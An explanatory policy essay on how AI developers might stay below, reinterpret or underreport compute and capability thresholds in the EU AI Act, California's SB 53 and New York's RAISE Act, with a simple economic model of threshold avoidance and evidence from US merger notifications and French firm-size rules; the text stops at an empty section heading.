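# Understating AI Capability to Avoid Regulatory and Contractual Triggers

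## What a trigger is and what counts as understatement

Laws, company safety policies and commercial contracts increasingly attach consequences to how large or capable an AI system is. For example, the European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) has "high impact capabilities", and with them systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a second developer stops at 0.9 × 10^25. The first has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The second starts with none of these duties, although customers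 might struggle to tell the two models apart.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The threshold therefore mostly determines who has to make the case. A developer above it bears the burden of proof and must meet the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers the argument. Below it, the developer owes at most the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates the model.

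A trigger is a condition that starts a duty, a payment, a loss of rights or a planned change of strategy when a system or company meets it. The threshold is the value at which that happens, such as 10^25 FLOP. Other triggers are not numerical. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, and some commercial contracts have depended on a declaration of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. When a trigger would be a burden, someone may gain by not meeting it or by appearing not to. Understatement is any conduct that makes a system or company look less capable, smaller or less covered by a rule than it is.

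### Why regulators count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week of continuous running. A developer would need about 53,000 A100s working at full speed to reach 10^25 operations in a week, or about 5,300 to reach it in ten weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million on newer rented chips, excluding staff and everything before the final run.

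Sources disagree about what the total should include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a large body of general data, because fine-tuning (later training on selected data) usually adds about 1 per cent and many firms repeat it. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. For a model near the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether it crosses, so two honest engineers may reach different answers.

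Regulators would rather know what a model can do and how much harm it could cause, but finding out requires testing a model that already exists. Training compute is easier to measure, so it serves as a proxy. The proxy is based on scaling laws, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls the bedrock of the approach. These laws describe how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls fairly predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks.

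The practical advantages matter as much. A developer can easily work out how much compute a large training run will use before it begins, because the chips and money have to be set aside in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions while the model is still being built. A cloud provider that rents out the chips can check usage without seeing the model's design or data. Since compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. European law already uses a similarly crude measure for online platforms, placing extra duties on those that reach 45 million monthly users.

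Heim and Koessler consider training compute hard to game because, with the same architecture and training algorithm, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. Staying under the threshold therefore also reduces the risk that the threshold is meant to catch. By contrast, a developer could lower its model's score on one benchmark and leave its abilities almost unchanged.

That argument depends on the words "the same algorithm". Developers constantly improve their algorithms, and each improvement lets them reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler accept this and regard it as natural progress rather than circumvention. Pistillo and Villalobos regard some of the same compute-saving methods as potential legal loopholes. The two positions are compatible because a method saves the same amount of compute whether a developer adopts it to reduce electricity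 costs or to avoid a regulator's attention, and nobody can tell which from the training compute alone.

Training compute has other weaknesses as a measure of capability. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each only roughly. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on certain tasks, abilities sometimes appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and the harm a model can do depends on who uses it and how well society can respond. Heim and Koessler collect estimates that work done after pre-training can raise ability by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers can also use more compute at inference, when the model answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, finds no existing regime that counts inference compute. It gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training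 in one design and perhaps 10^24 in a design that reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the direction of the effect is not in dispute.

Critics conclude that fixed compute thresholds will fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Defenders concede much of this. The Commission itself describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and Heim and Koessler want it used only as a first filter to select models for closer tests, which would then determine the safeguards each model needs. *Beyond Training* also keeps it as a pre-screen. If compute is only a first filter, missorting a few models does little damage, but the damage grows if developers can choose which side of the filter their models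 land on.

### Four kinds of conduct

The first kind is threshold avoidance, or staying below the line. A developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, learns what duties would follow, and uses 0.9 × 10^25 instead. This is normally lawful. If the smaller run produces a weaker model, the developer has understated nothing, and the rule has had an effect that lawmakers might welcome. The developer understates capability when it recovers the lost ability in a way that the compute count misses, so that an accurate count gives a false impression of the model. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, had this in mind when she wrote in 2024 that the European threshold rewards providers for getting under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

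In definitional arbitrage, a developer avoids a threshold by reinterpreting what it applies to, without changing the system. A developer might describe a heavily reworked model as a new one, so that the count of training operations restarts at zero. Or it might keep a powerful model in the laboratory, since the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Such readings are lawful as long as the wording supports them, but regulators can rule them out. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as work on the same model.

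Weak or absent testing matters most when the trigger is a capability that cannot be measured directly. The result then depends on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the model's full ability. A tester who gives the model no tools, little time and no task-specific training may record a low score and report it accurately. For this reason, Heim and Koessler hold that a thorough evaluation should include fine-tuning and other enhancements. Whether a weak test breaks the law depends on where the duty to test comes from. The AI Act requires evaluation above 10^25 FLOP, so a deliberately poor one could be a breach. If the duty comes only from a company's own safety framework, a weak test is illegal only if some law holds the company to that framework.

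Underreporting occurs when a system is over the threshold and the developer gives a figure or statement that suggests otherwise, or gives none. Giving a false figure to a regulator entitled to a true one is normally unlawful, but silence is unlawful only where there is a duty to disclose. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold, giving the amount of compute to two significant figures and the method of estimation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers that fail to do so, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Where no rule requires disclosure, a company that tells the public nothing about its training runs has done nothing unlawful, though outsiders may be just as badly informed.

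Lobbying to change a threshold is not a form of understatement, because it seeks to change the rule openly and doesn't make any model look smaller than it is. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on their own firms.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

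Lawyers distinguish avoidance, in which people lawfully arrange their affairs so that a duty never arises, from evasion, in which they break the law to escape a duty that applies to them. "Avoision" is conduct on the border between the two. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the term to the AI Act and set three tests. The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and make economic sense, for instance by saving compliance costs. One precedent they describe is a small 2001 vehicle that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less burdensome for light trucks than for passenger cars.

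The second test separates cases that look alike. A developer that trains a smaller, weaker model to escape the European duties is practising plain avoidance, because the law is meant for the most capable models and this is no longer one of them. A developer that trains a model below the threshold and then restores the missing ability by means that don't count toward it satisfies all three tests. Definitional arbitrage often satisfies them too. A false notification fails the first test and is evasion.

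None of the three tests concerns motive, so the label describes only how an act relates to a law. A firm can meet all three without ever having thought about the rule, because conduct that makes economic sense as a way around a rule may have happened for some other reason.

### Incentive and evidence

Yew and colleagues write that the AI Act is new and that little avoision in response to it has been documented so far, so they support their hypotheses with precedents from other industries. Those precedents show that firms sometimes redesign a product to leave a costly regulatory category, but they cannot show that a particular AI developer has done so. A motive isn't enough to prove it either, since every company near a costly threshold has a reason to stay under it.

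Each fact that might arouse suspicion can have an ordinary cause. A company may train a model with less compute than its predecessor because its algorithms improved, chips were scarce, or it wanted to sell something cheap to run. A vague figure for training compute may protect a trade secret, or it may be the best the company can give. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use. A safety report may be short because the launch was rushed. A company that declines to call its system AGI may doubt that it is, or may fear the ridicule and lawsuits that follow an exaggerated claim. Developers also have a strong incentive not to understate capability, because seeming capable helps them raise money and win customers, and this will often outweigh the wish to avoid a regulatory duty.

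Showing that an understatement was deliberate requires evidence linking the developer's choice to the threshold. An internal plan to cut back a training run because of the legal threshold would be enough, as would testimony from someone who took part in the decision. Records of chip use that contradict a notified figure would establish misreporting, though an error in the estimate would still have to be ruled out. Weaker evidence can come from finding more models just under a threshold than would be expected by chance. An accusation from a rival or former employee without supporting documents remains an allegation, even if the incentive makes it plausible.

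### Why safety planners use milestones

Like regulators and contracting parties, people who plan AI safety work in research groups, foundations and governments tie decisions to milestones. Forecasts differ widely, so these planners often cannot say when a given ability will arrive, but they can more easily say what they would do if it did. A foundation might plan to move money from long-term theory to urgent protective measures once AI systems can carry out most of the research that improves AI. A government might prepare an inspection regime to start when a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a plan takes little effort until the milestone is reached, and it avoids arguments about dates. It also commits people before commercial pressure or habit leads them to dismiss the latest advance. But the plan works only if the people who hold it learn that the milestone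 has passed. The developer will usually know first, and may owe new duties, lose contractual rights or face a public demand to slow down as soon as anyone else finds out.

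## The legal thresholds in Europe and the United States

The European Union, California and New York all attach legal duties to training compute. In each place, the developer makes the first measurement because only it has the full training records. The rules differ in where they set the threshold, whether anything besides compute counts, and whether a regulator can reclassify a particular model.

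### The lower European line

The lower European threshold determines whether a model counts as general-purpose. Under the AI Act, such a model must display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A small firm can't easily check itself against that wording, so the European Commission added a numerical "indicative criterion" in its 2025 guidelines. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters, the size that the Act's recitals associate with generality. The Commission raised the compute threshold after a public consultation because it decided that the smaller models among its examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits, did not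 represent what the Act should cover.

Above this threshold, a provider must document the model for the authorities, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free, open-source models may be exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk. An open-source developer therefore takes on more new duties at 10^25 FLOP than a commercial one.

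Training compute alone does not settle whether a model is general-purpose. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it lacks generality, and a model below that threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission gives eight examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP that would fall outside the definition if they can do only a narrow range of tasks, including models that transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather. It gives no example of a broadly capable model below the threshold, so a developer with a small but versatile model has only the general principle as guidance. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), although it will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court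 of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The presumption of systemic risk

The 10^25 threshold, unlike the lower one, is in the Act itself. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then, perhaps months before the model exists. If the estimate is below it, the provider should keep tracking its compute throughout the model's life, because later training can push the same model over the threshold.

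A provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to send its arguments with the notification. It can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider can also concede that the model is among the most advanced and argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason, but safeguards don't count as such a reason. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good filters still poses the risk, and the filters are part of how the provider meets its duties.

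If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if the decision is found to have relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, so a provider that gained acceptance by understating a model's ability could lose it.

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explained that a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use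 tools or work through long tasks). A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The timing of these duties favours models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider designated on capability or impact owes the systemic-risk duties only from the day the European Commission informs it. A provider that crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission owes them from the moment of crossing, and the Commission can fine it for the failure. A developer that stays at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore risks only future duties, whereas one that hides 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP also risks a penalty for the past. Crossing the threshold also makes a model more visible, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, as its *Article 52* page shows.

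The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3 per cent limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with €10 billion of turnover could owe €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find intent or negligence. It can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate.

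The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine providers began a year later. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models above the threshold are not yet subject to all the rules.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the European threshold, so a developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations has the full European duties and none in California.

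A developer becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It must then publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability could break this rule.

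The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its catastrophic risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. California can impose civil penalties only on these large developers, up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

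The transparency report need not include the training compute. A developer that believes it is below 10^26 operations does nothing, and the law has no equivalent of the European notification or public list. Developers cannot rebut the classification, and the state cannot designate a model below the threshold. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with less compute.

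New York began with a different test. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also applied to some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs so that it gains similar abilities. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the cost threshold for distilled models was $5 million, and California's law does not explicitly cover them.

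Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's more closely, the law firm Davis Polk reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a final version with the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue. It also notes that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. The law adopts California's definition of the models it covers, according to MultiState. A distilled model therefore seems to fall outside the law unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

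The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make detailed rules. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services and shares enforcement with the Attorney General.

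| Rule | Measure and line | Who measures | Main duties above the line | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP plus ability to generate language, images or video (indicative only) | Provider | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
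| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation | Provider, which notifies the Commission; Commission for designation | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same | Same |
| California, frontier developer | 10^26 operations | Developer | Transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements on catastrophic risk | No civil penalty under this law | 1 January 2026 |
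| California, large frontier developer | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Developer | The above, plus safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, large frontier developer | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Developer | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

### What a joint test leaves out

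In both states, the heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute condition and the revenue condition. In Europe, a model can count as having systemic risk because of its compute or because the Commission designates it, regardless of the provider's revenue.

The revenue condition leaves out laboratories with plenty of money and few customers. Funds from investors are not revenue, so a company could raise $5 billion, train a model far above 10^26 operations and owe only the lighter duties. It could afford the compute, since a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at the price per operation that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^25. An investor's revenue counts toward the $500 million only if the investor controls the laboratory or the same owner controls both. Because the test uses the preceding calendar year, a company whose revenue jumps from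 $100 million to $2 billion in 2026 does not become a large developer until 2027.

The compute condition excludes rich companies that train their models efficiently. A developer with $50 billion of revenue and a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under California's SB 53. New York's original cost test had a similar weakness, since a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million would have fallen below the $100 million threshold. More runs would have fallen below it as computing became cheaper.

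In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledge some of these gaps. They write that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. They accepted this to avoid burdening smaller companies. That choice is reasonable if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest firms' largest models, but not if algorithmic progress spreads those abilities quickly.

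### Federal rules

California took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order told companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, describing their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. California also adopted the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", but not the lower biological threshold.

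Skadden notes that SB 53 became law after Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, and in mid-2026 Pozza and colleagues still gave 1 January 2027 as the RAISE Act's start date. California and New York both let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

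### Moving the number

A company can also escape a threshold if the threshold is raised. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It would do this by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. The European Parliament and Council's regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change the figure, which remains in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July.

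Microsoft wanted the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that 10^25 was too blunt and caught models less capable than those legislators had intended to cover. It preferred testing capabilities directly, and proposed such tests as an optional alternative to counting compute. The proposal appears in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

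The Act gives this argument some support. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will change over time, so a threshold set in 2023 will catch more and more models that the definition was not meant to cover. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Rebuttal only partly solves this, because the duties apply in the meantime and the Commission has to examine each model. Article 52 also reserves the six-month reassessment for designated models, so a provider whose model was advanced when the provider notified the Commission has no equivalent way out after newer models overtake it.

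The case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that, as algorithms improve, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes more capable than one that used the same compute in 2023, yet it would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Microsoft itself acknowledged that a compute threshold can overlook substantial gains made with relatively little compute. In addition, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a stronger one. If the threshold is too low, providers face paperwork and some unnecessary duties, but if it is too high, the regulator may miss notifications it needs. How to weigh these drawbacks depends on whether the extra duties are meant for the leading models or for any model above a fixed level of danger. The Act's definition favours the first reading, though its concern with public safety gives some support to the second.

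Microsoft also warned that the draft guidelines could lead firms to skip minor safety modifications to stay below the threshold. The draft would have added the compute that a company used to modify someone else's model to the compute of the original, so a small firm that slightly modified a model just under 10^25 FLOP could have become responsible for a model with systemic risk. Microsoft was arguing for lighter rules and named no firm that had skipped modifications for this reason. In the final guidelines, the Commission instead used a separate test for companies that modify other providers' models, based on a third of the original compute.

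Reporting on the Commission's plans suggests that it may change the compute threshold before it has clearer criteria for designating models with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) describes an internal list of the rules that the Commission planned to work on that year. LexisNexis' summary of the same list, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), includes a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Both place the designation criteria among the items the Commission had set aside, though LexisNexis cautions that these might still appear during the year. If the Commission raised the threshold without clearer criteria, it would have to rely on designation for more models, while providers would have less idea of when to expect it. By April, the Commission had not committed to any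 change, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

In California, only the Legislature can change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the drafters removed that power, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

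## When staying below a threshold pays

A developer that can't get a threshold raised can still stay under it. Whether that pays depends on how much capability the developer would give up and how much the duties above the threshold would cost. A simple mathematical model makes this comparison exact, but it is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to AI companies.

### A model of the choice

Let C be the compute a developer uses for training. Suppose the finished model is worth v·log10(C) to the developer and each operation costs p. Then v is the value of a tenfold increase in compute. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP adds v, and going on to 10^26 adds v again, at ten times the price. The developer's net value is

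v·log10(C) − pC

This is highest when one more operation adds as much value as it costs, at C* = v/(p·ln 10), where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 10 is about 2.3. At C* the compute bill is about 43 per cent of v.

Now suppose a law sets a threshold T, and any run above T brings duties that cost K. Economists call such a jump a notch. A developer whose C* lies below T can ignore the law. A developer whose C* lies above T has two sensible options, which are to train at C* and pay K, or to stop at T. Stopping somewhere in between makes no sense, because a run slightly over T already costs K in full. With r = C*/T, going from T up to C* adds v·log10(r) in value and p(C* − T) in computing costs, so stopping at T pays when

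v·log10(r) − p(C* − T) < K

Since p = v/(C*·ln 10), this simplifies to

ln r − 1 + 1/r < (K/v)·ln 10

The right-hand side is also K divided by the compute bill for the preferred run, which makes it easier to compare with real costs.

| Preferred run as a multiple of the threshold (r) | K at which stopping starts to pay, as a share of v | The same K as a share of the preferred run's compute bill |
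|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1.6 | 4% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 19% |
| 5.7 | 40% | 92% |
| 100 | 157% | 362% |

Near the top of the curve, a developer loses almost nothing by choosing a slightly smaller run, so even a trivial K is enough to keep a developer that wanted 1.1 times the threshold below it. The loss grows quickly as the reduction gets larger. If K is 4 per cent of v, only developers whose preferred run is less than about 1.6 times the threshold stay below it. If K is 40 per cent of v, the limit is about 5.7 times.

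We should therefore expect real restraint from developers near the threshold. A laboratory that wants to train at a hundred times the threshold would shrink its run to stay below it only if K exceeded three and a half times its whole compute bill. It could still avoid K without giving up any capability, by arguing that the rule doesn't cover its model or by reporting a lower figure. So a claim to have stopped at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP is easier to believe from a firm whose last model used 0.7 × 10^25 than from one that has been training at 10^26.

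The result depends on the assumed shape of the value curve. If most customers choose whichever model is best, falling slightly behind is expensive and fewer developers hold back. Stopping at T is cheaper, and more common, if a developer can recover the lost ability without adding to the compute count. K may also change over time. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models French labour rules as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees plus a payroll tax in every later period. AI duties probably have the same two parts, since a company has to build an evaluation team once and then run evaluations for each model. A company that has already built the team has less reason to keep its next model small.

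### How large the cost is

Published estimates of K are poor. Yew and colleagues cite costs of up to €400,000 to bring some AI systems and models into compliance with the AI Act, or up to 17 per cent on top of development costs. These figures cover the Act in general rather than the duties for the largest models.

Heim and Koessler put the price of a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million. As a rough guide, treating euros and dollars as equal, a K of $400,000 would hold back only developers whose preferred run was below about 1.4 times the threshold. If K were 17 per cent of the compute bill, the limit would be about 1.9 times. The systemic-risk duties could well cost more than either figure, because they include adversarial testing and protection against theft. But even if they cost $7 million, as much as the threshold run, the limit would be only 2.7 times. At the same price per operation,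 a developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would spend $700 million on compute, and would stop at 10^25 only if the duties cost about $2.5 billion or more.

K does not include fines, which matter to a developer that crosses the threshold and hides it to avoid K. If K is €400,000 and the maximum fine is €300 million, as for a provider with €10 billion in turnover, hiding pays only if the chance of a full fine is below about 1 in 750. For a small provider with a K of €7 million and a maximum fine of €15 million, hiding pays if that chance is below about 47%. The Commission may fine much less than the maximum, which makes hiding more attractive. The penalty therefore deters large companies with modest compliance costs far more than small companies with high ones.

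### Mergers below the notification limit

Decades of records show how companies respond to thresholds in other fields. In the United States, firms planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and wait before closing the deal. In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the size threshold for notification from roughly $10 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change as a natural experiment. He compared newly exempt mergers with mergers large enough to require notification both before and after the change, and within each group he compared mergers between direct competitors with all others.

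In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann says that notifications fell by 70 per cent and investigations by 90 per cent after the merger notification threshold was raised. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among the newly exempt deals but not among the others. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) cites his estimate of up to 324 additional mergers between competitors per year in the following decade. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to firms responding to weaker scrutiny. The notification rule had been deterring mergers that the agencies never had to examine, so the number of mergers they blocked understated its effect. Enforcement counts could likewise understate the effect of an AI threshold that regulators raise.

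Kepler and colleagues looked for firms that shrank their deals to escape a duty still in force, whereas Wollmann's comparison shows what firms do once a duty disappears. They collected 19,886 American deals announced between 2001 and early 2020, measured how far each was from that year's notification limit, and counted the deals in bands $2.5 million wide. They estimated how many deals each band should contain by averaging the two bands beside it. By that estimate, the band just below the limit should have held 121 deals but held 176, and the band just above should have held 141 but held 96. The notch model predicts both the surplus below the limit, which statisticians call bunching, and the shortage above it.

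Bands can mislead because moving their edges changes the counts, so Kepler and colleagues also used a test by the economist Justin McCrary. The test fits a smooth curve to the data on each side of the limit and checks whether the two curves meet there. They did not, and the density of deals just above the limit was about half the density just below it.

Other evidence ties the gap to the law. The limit changes every year, and deals bunched just below the current year's limit but not the next year's. There was no bunching among hotel and real-estate deals, which never need notification. Of 50 made-up limits tested, only one gave a stronger result than the real one. Deals just below the limit were also more likely to include earn-outs, later payments that depend on how the acquired business performs and give the buyer more freedom in valuing the deal.

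Firms don't always bunch below a threshold, even when they have an incentive to. Wollmann found no bunching among mergers of kidney dialysis providers, which he attributed to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification.

Firms also responded by disclosing less about their deals. In about 60 per cent of the mergers in Wollmann's 2023 data, nobody published the price. After 2001, the number of deals with unpublished prices rose by nearly 50 per cent relative to deals with published ones. Wollmann could recover some of the missing prices because American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total spending on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million in cash on two acquisitions and disclosed a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million, so the majority of these deals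 would have needed notification under the old rule. He concluded that companies often withheld prices to avoid attracting the agencies' attention. A study limited to published prices would have missed much of this conduct.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a profit-sharing plan. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied this threshold with the same reasoning as the model above, in which each firm compares the profit from staying small with the profit from growing and paying for these duties. In tax records, they found a bulge of firms with 46 to 49 workers and a shortage of firms with 50 to about 59, a narrow range reaching only about a fifth above the threshold. From these distortions they estimated that the rules cost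 firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

Employers declare the head counts in those tax records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt the same measure from payroll records, which are hard to falsify because each worker's social security contributions depend on them and errors bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 vanished. At every size, many firms declared fewer workers than were on the payroll, which might be carelessness, but the share that did so jumped from about 50 to about 70 per cent at the threshold. Careless bookkeeping also would not explain why under-declaring by exactly one worker jumped among firms with 50 employees, and by exactly two among firms with 51.

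A false head count on the tax form carries little risk because it doesn't change the tax owed. But it is often the only public figure for a firm's size, so unions and employees rely on it. In practice, a firm's duties depended on the size it declared. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 per cent once the declared size passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much. They pointed out that workers are harder to hide than revenue, that France employed 2,190 inspectors, and that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as if firms were buying machines in place of staff. The last point is weak if the head count came from the same declarations, because underreporting workers also makes investment per worker look high. They also argued that their estimate rests mainly on the smaller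 number of firms at every size above 50, so it might hold without the spike. The payroll evidence is stronger on the spike itself, which seems to be mostly underreporting.

As the French case shows, a cluster of AI models just under 10^25 FLOP would be hard to interpret if the developers supplied the figures. The models could really be smaller, their figures could be understated, or the cluster could include both kinds, and only a second record that the developers don't control could distinguish them.

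### Banks and chips

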